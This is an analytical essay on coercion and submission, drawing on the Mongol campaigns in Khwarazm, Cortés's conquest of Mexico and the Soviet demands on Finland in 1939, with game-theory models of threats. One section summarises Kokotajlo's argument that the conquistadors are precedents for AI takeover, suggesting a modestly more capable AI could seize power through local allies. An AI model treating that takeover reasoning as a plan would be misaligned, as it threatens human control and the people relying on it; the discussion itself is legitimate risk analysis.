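Jochi first approached the town of Sighnaq. He sent ahead Hasan Hajji, a Muslim merchant in Mongol service who had relatives there, to urge the people to submit and so keep their lives and property. A crowd killed him before he could give this advice. Jochi's men attacked in relays from morning to night for seven days, took the town and killed almost everyone. Jochi then made Hasan Hajji's son governor of the survivors.

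Uzgend and Barjligh-Kent, two towns further on, put up little resistance, and the Mongols carried out no general slaughter there. At Ashnas, the next town, the garrison fought hard and most of its men died. When news of this reached Jand, the shah's commander fled across the desert by night with his army.

Jochi then sent an envoy, Chin-Temür, to the leaderless town of Jand. A crowd threatened to kill him too. He calmed them by reminding them what had happened to Hasan Hajji's murderers, and he made a treaty promising to keep the Mongol army away. He then told Jochi that the townspeople were weak and divided and had nearly killed him. Jochi had meant to rest his troops, but the report led him to march on Jand. The people shut the gates but hardly fought, and the Mongols climbed the walls with no one hurt on either side. They executed a few leading men who had insulted Chin-Temür, and kept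 everyone else on the plain for nine days while they looted the town.

The memory of Sighnaq saved the envoy's life and may have discouraged the people from fighting, but they still did not open their gates. The promise he had added to his warning soon proved worthless.

Juvaini dates the attack on Jand to April 1219. Historians usually put the start of the siege of Otrar in the autumn of that year, so his date is probably a year too early. If so, Jand fell in April 1220, after Bukhara and Samarkand, although Juvaini describes its fall first.

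### Zarnuq, Nur, Bukhara and Samarkand

On his own march from Otrar, Genghis Khan stopped first at Zarnuq. The townspeople withdrew to the citadel and at first meant to fight, because they thought the horsemen might be a single detachment. An envoy, Danishmand Hajib, told them that Genghis Khan had come in person with many thousands of warriors, and that if they resisted, the Mongols would level their citadel within an hour. He added that he was a Muslim like them, and that obedience would keep their lives and property safe. The townspeople made him swear to answer personally for any harm that came to those who obeyed, then sent out presents. The Mongols pulled down the citadel and took the young men to use in the attack on Bukhara, but let everyone else go home.

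In Juvaini's account, the envoy warned about the size of the army. He named no town that the Mongols had already punished, and Otrar was still holding out.

At Nur the Mongol vanguard rode up slowly with ladders held in front of the horses, and the watchman took it for a caravan. The people doubted that Genghis Khan had come himself, and they feared what the shah would do if they surrendered. After many exchanges of envoys, they agreed to submit.

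The demands then grew. The commander of the vanguard accepted a small gift of food. Genghis Khan next told the townspeople to hand the town to his general Sübetei, and they had to leave their houses for the army to loot, keeping only their animals and what they needed to live. Finally he asked how much the shah had taken from them in fixed taxes and told them to pay the same amount, 1,500 dinars. Half of it came from the women's ear-rings. Schelling warned that compliance could bring further demands like these, but the Mongols kept to each bargain and harmed nobody.

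The Mongols reached Bukhara in February or March 1220, depending on the chronicler. Twenty thousand of the shah's troops left the city, and Mongol patrols destroyed them at the Amu Darya. The next day the townspeople opened the gates. Genghis Khan told them that he was God's punishment for their sins, demanded the buried wealth of 280 rich men, and posted officials to stop his soldiers from molesting them. Some of the garrison still held the citadel, so he had the town set on fire to get at them, and most of it burned within days. Much of the garrison was Qanqli, a Turkic people, and when the citadel fell, the Mongols killed every Qanqli male taller than the butt of a whip. They spared the other inhabitants but took the young men for the next siege.

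On the way to Samarkand, Genghis Khan left alone the villages that submitted. Sar-i-Pul and Dabusiya resisted even though Bukhara had just fallen, and he left troops to besiege them.

People had expected Samarkand to hold out for years. Juvaini puts its garrison at 110,000 men and twenty elephants. Genghis Khan spent a day or two riding round the walls, and two days of fighting followed. On the second day, the wounded elephants trampled their own side. The townspeople were divided, but the next day the city's judge and other religious leaders went out to negotiate, and the city opened a gate. The Mongols looted it and killed people they found hiding, but exempted those under the religious leaders' protection, whom Juvaini counts at more than 50,000. They soon took the citadel. They shaved the captured Turkish soldiers' foreheads in the Mongol style to calm them, then killed them all that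 night. The people who remained in the city paid 200,000 dinars for having survived.

### Did the early examples make later towns submit?

In likely order of date, with Sighnaq's place uncertain, the seven towns look like this.

| Town | Earlier punishment the people probably knew of | What they did | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otrar | None nearby | Fought | About six months |
| Sighnaq | None recorded | Killed the envoy and fought | Seven days |
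| Zarnuq | None recorded; Otrar was under siege | Submitted after a warning | No siege |
| Nur | None recorded | Submitted after talks | No siege |
| Bukhara | None recorded | Townspeople submitted, citadel fought | Two days, then several more for the citadel |
| Samarkand | Bukhara | Townspeople submitted after two days of fighting, citadel fought | About a week |
| Jand | Sighnaq | Shut the gates but barely fought | Apparently a day or so |

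Three towns therefore yielded before they are known to have heard of any punishment nearby. This fits the chain-store prediction that early targets submit on suspicion alone better than the idea that a newcomer must first make an example of someone. But the three towns do not seem to have reasoned as the model's cities do, because their doubts were not about the conqueror's will. The people of Zarnuq and Nur doubted his capability, since they were unsure whether the main army was really there, and they yielded once they believed it was.

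Later towns had more examples to learn from but did not submit more readily. At Khojend, a commander with a thousand men on a river island held off 20,000 Mongols and 50,000 conscripts from conquered towns before he escaped by boat. Urganch, the capital of Khwarazm, fought street by street. Tirmiz refused to surrender, and the Mongols stormed it after eleven days and killed everyone. Its people had relied on their strong fortress, half of which stood in the river, so they too seem to have been judging whether the Mongols could take it.

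Balkh, across the river, submitted. Its leading men came out with presents, but the shah's son was still fighting in the area and the Mongols did not trust them. The Mongols took the people out on to the plain, supposedly to be counted, and killed them. Anyone who learned what had happened there had less reason to surrender.

The shah's strategy explains much of the early submission. He put his troops into garrisons instead of meeting the Mongols with one army. According to Encyclopedia.pub, a reference site, his whole army numbered between 40,000 and 200,000, with most of it in the cities. No town could therefore expect a relief army, and resistance was unlikely to succeed. The garrisons also had weak ties to the townspeople. HistoryNet describes many of the soldiers as foreign Turkish mercenaries who oppressed the local population. At Jand and Bukhara, the townspeople surrendered after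 most of the soldiers had left.

The Mongols usually spared townspeople who opened the gates, but they killed soldiers who surrendered. At Fanakat, on the Syr Darya, the garrison fought for three days and then begged for mercy, and the Mongols executed every man. If other garrisons heard of this, they had reason to fight on, which may be why the citadels of Bukhara and Samarkand resisted after the townspeople had yielded. At Samarkand a thousand soldiers cut their way out through the Mongol lines, and another thousand fought in the mosque until it burned down around them.

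Each conquest also made the next easier by supplying the Mongols with conscripts. They used young men from Zarnuq against Bukhara, men from Bukhara and Otrar against Samarkand, and men from Samarkand against Urganch and in Khorasan, the province to the south-west. At Bukhara, the bodies of conscripts helped to fill the citadel's moat. Towns attacked later therefore faced a larger army, so their surrender need not mean that they had learned anything about the Mongols' willingness to punish.

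### What punishment cost the Mongols

The Mongols lost time and men in the sieges. Two of Genghis Khan's sons spent about six months besieging Otrar, and Juvaini writes that many Mongols died in the fight for the citadel. Genghis Khan limited the delay by moving on with part of his army. He left Sighnaq to Jochi, who took revenge on the town in a week.

The Mongols lost few soldiers when they killed people in a town that had already fallen, but the killing destroyed wealth. Nur could pay its 1,500 dinars because its people were still alive. At Urganch the Mongols burned the houses as they advanced, then realised they were burning the treasure they had come for and stopped using fire. They tried to cut off the city's water instead and lost 3,000 men at a bridge.

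Transoxiana took years to recover. Bukhara's people scattered into the villages after 1220, and according to Encyclopaedia Iranica's article on the city, it became populous and prosperous again only under Ögedei, who reigned from 1229 to 1241. Repeated conscription ruined the country around Samarkand. Juvaini thought that by about 1260 parts of Transoxiana had regained their old prosperity and others had nearly done so. He thought Khorasan, where the Mongols had massacred people several times, would never regain even a tenth of its former population.

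The Mongols' own officials came to recognize what they lost by destroying cities. In 1238–39 a sieve-maker from a village near Bukhara led a revolt that briefly drove the Mongols out of the city. After crushing it, Mongol soldiers wanted to kill or enslave the inhabitants. Mahmud Yalavach, the minister who governed the region, asked how a few ignorant people could justify destroying a city that the Mongols had spent so long restoring. He got the decision referred to Ögedei, who spared the city. The revolt also shows that the memory of 1220 did not prevent rebellion in Bukhara for even twenty years.

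Unlike Kreps and Wilson's weak conqueror, the Mongols gained plunder, slaves and craftsmen from punishment, which offset part of their losses. Juvaini writes that Genghis Khan distributed 30,000 craftsmen from Samarkand alone among his sons and kinsmen. Where such gains covered the losses, the Mongols had a reason to carry out the punishment even if nobody else would learn of it.

### Were the massacres meant as signals?

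Many historians think the killing was meant as a message. Gießauf, in *A Programme of Terror and Cruelty*, writes that the Mongols called a town that would not surrender *mo balyq*, "bad city", and killed its people outside the walls as a warning to others. His main witnesses are churchmen who lived through the invasion of Hungary and Dalmatia in 1241–42, including Roger of Torre Maggiore, who spent months as a prisoner of the Mongols. Their accounts are good evidence that the Mongols used terror on purpose by then, but not of what Genghis Khan intended twenty years earlier. For the shah's lands Gießauf relies on Juvaini, citing passages that include the killing of the soldiers at Samarkand and the massacre at Balkh. The people of both cities had already submitted, so neither case fits a simple rule that the Mongols killed those who resisted.

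Samuel White, writing in the Lieber Institute's *Laws of Yesterday's Wars Symposium*, also thinks the violence was rational. He argues that fear brought in wealth and saved Mongol lives, and that the Mongols valued keeping their word, including the promise to spare enemies who submitted. He rejects the historian J. J. Saunders's older view that the Mongols destroyed towns out of "some blind unreasoning fear and hatred of urban civilisation". The Mongols carefully picked out craftsmen and chose to stop burning Urganch, which counts against Saunders's view. But the clearest statement of the promise that White cites is an order the later ruler Möngke gave his brother in the 1250s, and the treaty at Jand and the massacre at Balkh suggest that Mongol commanders in 1220 were less strict about keeping their word.

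Revenge explains some of the killing without assuming that it was meant to impress others. Juvaini presents the slaughter at Sighnaq as vengeance for one murdered envoy. White quotes the *Secret History*, the Mongols' own chronicle, on the earlier defeat of the Tatars, a rival steppe people. Genghis Khan's council decided to avenge the Mongols' fathers and grandfathers by killing every Tatar male taller than the linchpin of a cart wheel. The height rule for the Qanqli at Bukhara is so similar that the Mongols may simply have been treating them as a beaten enemy tribe. An army far from home also had a practical reason to kill soldiers it could not guard. Gießauf mentions that the historian John Masson Smith has proposed demographic motives for the massacres.

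The evidence does not settle the question, partly because so much of it comes from one man, Juvaini. Edinburgh University Press' *Ta'rikh-i Jahan-Gusha*, an edition of the Persian text, dates the start of his work to 1252 or 1253, more than thirty years after the events. His family had made its career in Mongol service, and he became governor of Baghdad. Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that he wrote the book in the few hours when his caravan halted at night, apparently never revised it, and expected educated readers to read between the lines. A writer in his position had reason to present the victims as having brought disaster on themselves, which could make the link between resistance and massacre look more consistent than it was.

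The problem is worst for Sighnaq and Jand, the clearest case of one town learning from another's fate. Juvaini's translator, J. A. Boyle, points out that the contemporary Muslim historians Ibn al-Athir, Juzjani and Nasawi do not mention Jochi's expedition at all. Chinese sources record only that he attacked several towns there.

The numbers are not very trustworthy. Juvaini reports more than 30,000 Qanqli killed at Bukhara, more than 30,000 Qanqli and other Turks killed at Samarkand, and 30,000 craftsmen and as many conscripts taken at Samarkand. The repeated 30,000 looks more like a conventional figure than a count. *The Blood Clot*, a modern popular account, puts only about 500 men in the citadel of Bukhara after the rest of the garrison had fled. Juvaini himself left out the number of dead at Urganch because the figure he had heard was too high for him to believe.

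Towns further west would have had only reports like these to rely on. Juvaini tells of a man who escaped from Bukhara to Khorasan and, when asked what had happened, said, "They came, they sapped, they burnt, they slew, they plundered and they departed." He left out that the townspeople had opened the gates and that Genghis Khan had spared their lives, which his listeners would most need to know when the Mongols reached them.

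## Cortés in Mexico, 1519–1521

Hernán Cortés landed on the Gulf coast of Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. People there knew far less about him than the towns of Transoxiana had known about Genghis Khan. In August he left 150 men to build a fort at Vera Cruz and marched inland with 300 foot soldiers and 15 horsemen. He was heading for Tenochtitlan, the island capital of the Mexica (usually called the Aztecs), whose ruler, Moctezuma, took tribute from much of central Mexico.

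*Second Letter of Hernando Cortés to Charles V* is Cortés's own account of the campaign, written in October 1520 while the war was still going on. The governor of Cuba considered him a rebel and had sent an army to arrest him, so he needed the king's approval and had reason to flatter himself. His figures for enemy armies, such as the 149,000 men he says attacked his camp one morning, are hard to believe.

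### From the coast to Tlaxcala

Cortés fought an early battle at Putunchán, on the Grijalva river, because the people would not let him into their town. Afterwards he accepted them as friends and vassals. Months later Tuchintecla, a lord further up the coast, sent him gold and offered a yearly tribute. Tuchintecla's friends at Putunchán had told him about both the war and the peace that followed, whereas the refugee from Bukhara had not mentioned any peace. Tuchintecla was also an enemy of the Mexica, and he offered the tribute on condition that the Mexica stay out of his land.

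Local quarrels helped Cortés elsewhere too. Moctezuma had recently forced the people of Cempoala, near Vera Cruz, under his rule, and they complained that he took their sons for sacrifice. They asked Cortés for protection. He agreed, and took some of their leading men with him as security for the garrison he was leaving behind.

Cortés also ran his ships aground. By his own account, he did it to stop his men from deserting, and he told them that the ships were no longer seaworthy. The act resembles a commitment device, since an army that cannot leave has to fight, but nothing in his account suggests that he meant the Mexica to draw any conclusion from it.

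Cortés's threats had little effect at first. In a valley on the way inland, he told the local lord that the king of Spain honoured those who obeyed and punished those who did not, and asked for some gold as a sign of homage. The lord had already asked in astonishment who was not a subject of Moctezuma. He replied that he would hand over the gold, and himself, if Moctezuma ordered it. Cortés could not risk a fight there, so he hid his annoyance and said that the order would soon come. In the chain-store game, a coercer that lets a refusal pass shows that it is weak, but Cortés avoided this by acting as if the lord had not refused.

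The Cempoalans advised Cortés to go through Tlaxcala, an independent province that had held out against Moctezuma's family for generations. He sent four of them ahead to speak for him, but they did not persuade the Tlaxcalans. Two came back saying that the Tlaxcalans had tied them up to kill them, and large forces attacked the Spaniards. Cortés had cannon, crossbows and 13 horses, and his men killed many people with almost no losses. He would also ride out before dawn and burn villages. When fifty men arrived with food and looked closely at the camp's defences, he questioned several of them separately, decided that they were spies, and had his men cut off the hands of all fifty. He sent them back to tell their general that whenever he came, by day or night, "they would see what we were".

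Some days later, Cortés made a surprise attack on a large town, whose people ran into the streets unarmed. Their leaders begged him to stop, and he did. The next day the general, Xicotencatl, came to submit. He said that his people had gone without salt and cotton rather than serve Moctezuma, and that they had now fought the Spaniards with their full strength by day and night and failed.

The Tlaxcalans thus tested the newcomer before they believed him, as the first entrants did in Tingley and Walter's experiment. The indigenous account in the Florentine Codex differs. The friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled this history decades later, in Nahuatl and Spanish, from what Nahuatl speakers told him. In *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 10*, the Tlaxcalans learn from what happens to someone else. The Spaniards wipe out the Otomis of Tecoac, a people living on Tlaxcalan land, and the Tlaxcalans hear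 of it, take fright and meet to discuss what to do.

Some of Cortés's own men called him a madman who had led them somewhere they could not get out of, and talked of going back to the sea without him.

### What happened at Cholula

Moctezuma's envoys had watched the war in Tlaxcala. They had come to offer Cortés a yearly tribute of gold, slaves and cloth if he stayed away from Moctezuma's lands. The envoys and the Tlaxcalans each warned him against the other. Cortés was pleased by the quarrel, thanked both sides and let each think it was the one he preferred.

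The envoys invited Cortés to Cholula, a city friendly to Moctezuma and hostile to Tlaxcala. He told its nobles to appear within three days and become vassals of the king, or he would destroy them as rebels. Nearly all of them came the next day and promised obedience. He entered the city in October 1519 with several thousand Tlaxcalans. A few days later his men and their allies killed many of its people, more than 3,000 by his count.

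Cortés presents the killings as a response to a plot. He saw a blocked road, pits, and stones piled on the roofs, and his hosts gave him less food each day. A local woman told his interpreter that Moctezuma's troops were waiting nearby and that the people had sent their families away. A man Cortés questioned in private confirmed it. Cortés then locked the nobles in a room and had a gun fired as the signal to attack.

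Bernal Díaz del Castillo, a soldier on the expedition, supports Cortés's account. In the passage Fitch (2004) prints in *Spaniards Attack Cholulans*, Cortés accuses the nobles of having pots of salt, peppers and tomatoes ready to cook the Spaniards. They admit the plan but say that Moctezuma ordered it. Díaz also calls the killing a blow that the Cholulans would remember forever, so he saw it as a lesson as well as a defence.

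The friar Bartolomé de las Casas, a critic of the conquest, denied that the Cholula massacre was an act of defence. According to Mexica Podcast's *Cholula Massacre*, he called it a staged punishment meant to spread terror and thought that most of the dead were porters. Francisco de Aguilar, a conquistador who later became a friar, also said that the victims were porters and water-carriers.

Sahagún's informants blamed the Tlaxcalans for the attack on Cholula. In *Florentine Codex, Book 12, Ch 11*, edited by James Lockhart, the Tlaxcalans tell the Spaniards that the Cholulans are evil and as strong as the Mexica, and persuade them to attack. The Cholulans gather unarmed in the temple courtyard, suspecting nothing, and the Spaniards block the exits. Sahagún's Spanish version adds that the Spaniards took offence and suspected treason because the Cholulans had greeted them with neither war nor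 peace. The Tlaxcalans also had a grievance, since by their tradition Cholula had tortured one of their envoys.

The pits and barricades are weaker evidence of an ambush than Cortés thought. Cholula's enemies had come within a few miles of it in great numbers, and a frightened city might block its streets and send its families away without planning an attack. The confessions are also weak evidence, because they came from prisoners. But Sahagún's informants were mostly from the Mexica's own city and its neighbour, and had no reason to admit that Moctezuma had a hand in a plot. The explanations are also compatible, since Cortés may have sincerely believed a story that his allies had reasons to tell him, and may have chosen a punishment that others would hear about.

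Cholula had already promised obedience when the killing began. By the rule set out earlier, massacring people who have complied should make others less willing to comply. Cortés reduced the damage by insisting that there had been treachery and by conciliating the survivors. He freed two of the captive nobles to call the people back, and he says the city was full again the next day. He later released the others and made peace between Cholula and Tlaxcala.

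Cortés also used the massacre to threaten Moctezuma. He told the envoys that the Cholulans had blamed their master, and that he would now come as an enemy. Moctezuma sent gold plate and 1,500 pieces of cotton cloth, denied everything and again asked him to stay away. When Cortés insisted, Moctezuma agreed to receive him, but still sent more envoys with gold, offering regular payments if he would turn back. Moctezuma had been willing to pay since the war in Tlaxcala, so Cholula can explain at most why he finally agreed to the visit.

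Indigenous accounts describe great fear. In Sahagún's text, after Cholula the common people went about as if the earth were moving and dreaded the men dressed in iron and the panting dogs that ran ahead of them. León-Portilla's *The Broken Spears* reprints a report of the strangers and their huge dogs that left Moctezuma feeling as if his heart had shrivelled. But *As if His Heart Died*, an article on these passages, interprets the pain and fright in them as Nahua ways of describing illness, so they are weak evidence that threats had broken Moctezuma's nerve.

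### A hostage who gives the orders

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan in November 1519. By his own account, he seized Moctezuma six days later. In the chapter of the Florentine Codex that Fitch (2004) reprints as *Cortes Puts Moctezuma under House Arrest*, the Spaniards seize Moctezuma as soon as they reach the palace, then fire a cannon, and people flee in all directions.

Cortés says he seized Moctezuma because he feared that Moctezuma might change his mind and destroy the Spaniards, and because he thought that Moctezuma's subjects would submit more easily if he controlled their ruler. His pretext was a lord called Qualpopoca, whose men had killed two Spaniards near the coast. Moctezuma sent for Qualpopoca, and the Spaniards burned him and the others they held responsible in a public square, without any disturbance. That day Cortés also put Moctezuma in irons for a few hours.

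Holding Moctezuma hostage solved the problem that Cortés had met in the valley, where the lord would give up his gold only on Moctezuma's order. Moctezuma had a long record of punishing disobedience, and people kept obeying him when Cortés chose the orders. Moctezuma sent officials to show the Spaniards his gold mines, had a map of the coast painted for them, and set up a farm for the Spanish king.

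Cortés admits that neither demands nor shows of force could move Cacamazin, the lord of the nearby city of Texcoco, when he rebelled. Moctezuma warned that a war would be dangerous and instead used men in his pay among Cacamazin's followers, who lured their lord to a lakeside palace, forced him into a boat and delivered him to Cortés. Cortés, who had an obvious interest in reporting such a scene, writes that Moctezuma soon afterwards gathered his lords and asked them in tears to serve the Spanish king, and that they agreed before a notary.

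Cortés borrowed the reputations of Moctezuma and Tlaxcala, which influenced different people. Using Moctezuma's name helped Cortés persuade the ruler's subjects but hurt him with Moctezuma's enemies. Coatelicamar, an independent lord, let Cortés's prospectors see his mines only if their Mexica guides stayed behind. Tlaxcala's support impressed such people because the Tlaxcalans had never submitted to Moctezuma. Cortés needed both kinds of backing, but the more openly he relied on one, the harder it became to keep the other.

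### The rising and the flight of 1520

In the spring of 1520 the army from Cuba landed under Pánfilo de Narváez. According to Cortés, Narváez promised Moctezuma that he would free him, arrest Cortés and leave the country. Moctezuma could now see that the Spaniards were divided, and Cortés says that Moctezuma allied with Narváez. Cortés left a garrison in the capital, marched to the coast with 250 men and captured Narváez in a night attack. Most of the defeated soldiers joined him.

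While Cortés was away, on 22 May, the garrison and its allies attacked the Mexica during the festival of Toxcatl. LibreTexts' *Remembering the Toxcatl Massacre* notes that the Spaniards claimed self-defence, that the indigenous version is very different, and that the attack set off the war. One picture in the Florentine Codex shows Spaniards ordering the Mexica to prepare the festival. If that is right, the people who died were obeying Spanish orders. Cortés instead blames Narváez's promises. He says the Mexica expected the two Spanish armies to do each other serious damage, and planned meanwhile to kill the men he had left in the city and then attack all the remaining Spaniards.

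Cortés got back into the city in late June, and the Mexica besieged him in his quarters. He brought out the captive Moctezuma to calm the crowd, but a stone hit Moctezuma on the head, and Cortés says he died three days later. Other accounts accuse the Spaniards of murdering him. The Mexica had already stopped obeying Moctezuma before his death.

Cortés then threatened to go on killing and burning until nothing was left of the city or its people. The Mexica leaders did not doubt that he meant it. They answered that they could lose 25,000 men for every Spaniard and still win, and they demanded only that he leave. The Spaniards were short of food and water, and only one causeway out of the city remained. The threat failed because the Mexica thought they could defeat him, and because after Toxcatl they had little reason to expect safety if they gave in.

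The Mexica also deceived Cortés with an offer of peace. Some of their leaders asked him to bring them a captured high priest, who would arrange it. He brought the priest out, the leaders announced a truce, and Cortés went to eat. Before he had finished, the Mexica had retaken the bridges on his route out of the city.

The Spaniards fled by night, carrying a portable bridge and as much gold as they could. Cortés counted 150 Spaniards and more than 2,000 allies dead. Modern estimates of the Spanish losses are 800 or more.

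The survivors reached Tlaxcala unsure whether their allies would protect them or kill them. Cortés's men wanted to go down to the coast, but he refused because he thought showing fear would be the quickest way to make his allies change sides. The Tlaxcalans stood by him. They had lost sons and brothers in the fighting and wanted revenge on the Mexica, so their loyalty did not depend only on what they thought of Cortés.

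He then attacked Tepeaca, a province allied with the Mexica where people had killed ten or twelve Spaniards. He enslaved many of its inhabitants, partly, he wrote, "to strike terror into the Culuans", his name for the Mexica. Soon afterwards the lord of another town asked for his help against a Mexica garrison that was mistreating the people, and the townspeople rose against it as Cortés arrived.

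### The siege of 1521

Tenochtitlan never gave in to a threat again. According to Kokotajlo's *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), Cortés began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards, 16 cannon, 13 boats and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous warriors. The Mexica had between 80,000 and 300,000 warriors. By then smallpox had spread through the country, killing people on all sides.

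In the chapter Fitch (2004) reprints as *Spaniards Besiege Tenochtitlan with Brigantines*, cannon knock down a wall, the defenders scatter, and Cortés's allies advance and fill the canals with stones and adobe. This was brute force in Schelling's sense. By Kokotajlo's figures, Spaniards were at most slightly more than 1% of the attackers.

### The conquest as a precedent for AI takeover

Kokotajlo wrote his post for AI Impacts, a research group, and the AI researcher Carl Shulman has used the same analogy. Kokotajlo was answering the view that an AI could take over the world only if it was stronger than everyone else combined. He compared Cortés with Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal. All three began with a tiny share of the power in their region, knew little about the region, and fought rivals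 on their own side. He argued that they had better technology, though not overwhelmingly better, and more experience of dealing with strangers. A somewhat more capable AI might therefore take over without miraculous weapons. Kokotajlo stressed that he was not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI.

Critics, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was the main reason the conquests in the Americas succeeded. Kokotajlo at first accepted the caveat that such conquests may be possible only in times of chaos and disruption, but he withdrew it after reading three history books. He pointed out that plague played no part in Afonso's success. He also argued that losing even nine-tenths of its population would cut an empire's power only about tenfold, which is small compared with the odds Cortés faced. Barnett thought a society that had lost so many people would barely function.

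Cortés entered Tenochtitlan and ruled through Moctezuma before smallpox spread, so disease cannot explain his success as a coercer. But he lost that control within months, and the lasting conquest came after the epidemic. Afonso de Albuquerque's conquests are weaker evidence against the disease explanation than they seem, because he wanted ports rather than whole empires and had more support from home.

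The other difficulty is that most of the army was not Spanish. One could say that Tlaxcala and its neighbours defeated the Mexica with Spanish help, so the case shows little about what a small force can do. Kokotajlo makes the allies part of his argument. He suggests imagining a war between two groups of humans in which the side with AI advisers wins and the advisers end up in charge. He also argues that no local ruler managed to play the Spaniards off against one another because they were presumably united where it mattered. Moctezuma did try, through Narváez, and Cortés nearly lost everything as a result.

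On this reading, an AI would need an ally like the one Cortés found in Tlaxcala, a group that has its own enemies and trusts the newcomer enough to fight beside it. Tlaxcala's trust proved misplaced, as the Spaniards later broke the treaties with their allies and took control of the whole region.

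## Soviet demands on Finland in 1939 and the record of threats between states

In the autumn of 1939 the Soviet Union demanded parts of Finland's territory, and the Finnish government, like Tlaxcala, had to decide how far to trust a stronger power. The Finns knew far more about Stalin than Tlaxcala had known about Cortés, but they still had to guess whether Stalin would stop once he got what he asked for.

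### The crisis and the war

Stalin had watched Hitler expand in central Europe and was preparing for a German attack on the Soviet Union. Leningrad (now St Petersburg) was only about 30 kilometres from the Finnish border, and he doubted that Finland could or would stop a German army heading for the city. According to Todd Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion*, Moscow wanted a naval base on the Hankö peninsula, a new border on the Karelian isthmus, islands in the Gulf of Finland and the right to anchor in important Finnish ports. In exchange, Moscow offered a thinly populated part of Soviet Karelia about twice the size of the land it asked for.

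The Soviets began with what they called friendly persuasion and moved on to threats of war. The Finns made counteroffers, and Stalin softened some of his demands. At one stage his negotiators pointed to a map and kept asking, "would you perhaps give up this island?" They wanted to find out how much the Finns would surrender. The Finns saw this and refused to cooperate.

Stalin had reasons to avoid a war, which would distract him from the larger one he expected and might bring in Britain, France or the United States. But he believed that his army would win easily and that the Finns would not dare to fight, so he changed his demands little. On 30 November 1939 the Soviet army attacked. After more than three months of winter fighting, Finland asked for peace and gave up more land than Moscow had first demanded. The war killed perhaps 127,000 Soviet soldiers, and the Finns destroyed thousands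 of Soviet tanks and aircraft.

Finland, a country of fewer than four million people, refused partly because giving up the land would have weakened its defence. A Soviet army starting from the new border and bases would have had a shorter way to go. There were also recent examples of what yielding could lead to. Czechoslovakia had handed over the Sudetenland, with its border fortifications, in 1938, and German troops were in Prague within six months. In the weeks before the Finns went to Moscow, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania had accepted Soviet garrisons under threat. Nobody yet knew how that would end, but the Soviet Union annexed all three in the summer of 1940.

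Fear of further demands was only part of the Finnish debate. The foreign minister, Eljas Erkko, thought Stalin was bluffing, while Marshal Mannerheim, who would have to command the army, wanted to concede more. In the compliance rule v < (p − q) × H, Erkko's belief corresponds to a small p, and the fear of further demands, given the fate of Czechoslovakia, corresponds to a large q. Either belief is a reason to refuse, so we cannot tell from the refusal alone which one decided the matter.

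### Why strong coercers ask for too much

Sechser based his explanation of such failures on the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other can only accept or reject the offer. If the second player rejects it, both get nothing. In Sechser's version, the target already owns the thing in dispute, and refusing starts a war in which both sides suffer losses and the winner takes all of the disputed good.

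Suppose a territory is worth 100 to each side, the coercer would win a war 70 percent of the time, and each side would suffer losses worth 20 in the fighting. If the target fought, it would keep 30 on average and lose 20, leaving it with 10, so it would accept any demand up to 90. The coercer expects 50 from a war and would rather settle for anything above that. If the coercer knew all these numbers, it would ask for 90 and get it.

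War happens because the coercer does not know how much the target would lose by fighting. Suppose it knows only that the loss would be between 0 and 40, with every figure equally likely. A demand of 70 is safe, because even a target that would lose nothing by fighting would accept it. Each point above 70 gains the coercer more if the target yields, but raises the chance of refusal by 2.5 percentage points. The best demand is 80, which the target refuses a quarter of the time.

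If the coercer were stronger, so that a war would cost it only 4, its best demand would rise to 88 and the chance of refusal to 45 percent. If instead the original coercer faced a more determined target, whose cost of war it put between 0 and 25, its best demand would be 72.5 and the chance of refusal would fall to 10 percent. Sechser likewise concludes from his own model that power leads coercers to run greater risks, and that threats succeed more often against targets that coercers believe to be resolute, because coercers ask them for less.

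In *Goliath's Curse*, Sechser (2010) added the target's fear that yielding will give it a reputation as an easy victim and invite new demands. In the first example, each side would lose 20 by fighting and both know it. If the target expects yielding to lead to further losses worth 25, it will concede no more than 65. The coercer still prefers 65 to the 50 it expects from war, so it can ask for 65, or ask for 80 and give back something worth 15. But if it thinks the target's fear is worth only 10, it will ask for 80 and offer nothing, and the target will fight.

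Sechser argues that powerful states are more likely to offer too little compensation for the concessions they demand. A powerful state can easily come back for more, so a reputation for giving in would hurt its target more, and the coercer cannot see how much. Sechser illustrates the argument with the crisis of 1939, in which Stalin offered land and reduced his demands, but not enough for the Finns to accept.

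Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, accept that targets refuse because they fear future demands, but doubt that they are trying to look tough. In their view, the target may conclude that the coercer will press intolerable demands whatever the target does, and so keep what it has for as long as it can. The two explanations differ on whether the target thinks resistance can change the coercer's later behaviour. In Sechser's account, even a defeat could benefit Finland if it taught Stalin to expect a hard fight next time.

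In *The Art of Coercion*, the political scientist Reid Pauly (2025) argues that side payments do not remove the suspicion that makes the target refuse, because a coercer that plans to demand more can still be generous the first time. The Soviet offer of Karelian forest fits this argument, since it did nothing to make a second demand less likely.

Yielding can also protect a reputation better than fighting. Treisman (2004) modelled a state that faces several challengers with limited resources, and found that giving way to one may save the strength it needs to deter the others. When fighting uses up a lot of resources, the state always gives way to at least one challenger in his models. This would have given Finland little reassurance, because the next demand was likely to come from the same neighbour, strengthened by what it had already gained.

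In the model, a newcomer's chance of success depends on whether the target expects to face it again. Ellsberg's bank robber did not have to worry about the teller's reputation, because she wanted money once and would then be gone. A coercer that plans to stay and has never shown it can be satisfied has to ask for less or offer more than one with a record of stopping once its demands are met.

### Two hundred and ten threats

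A single crisis can illustrate a model but can hardly test it, so Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected every case he could find in which one state explicitly demanded that another materially change the existing situation and threatened military force if it did not. He searched existing databases of international disputes and crises, collections of case studies, and histories of conflict.

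His rules exclude China's 1950 warning to the United States not to cross the 38th parallel in Korea, because American forces had not yet crossed it. They also exclude the Greek and Turkish flag-plantings on a disputed islet in 1996, because each side planted its flag first and then told the other to give up its claim, which required no action. He also left out threats made during a war, threats against rebels or terrorists, and demands that were not explicit. He kept threats that the coercer may never have meant, since targets at the time could not be sure.

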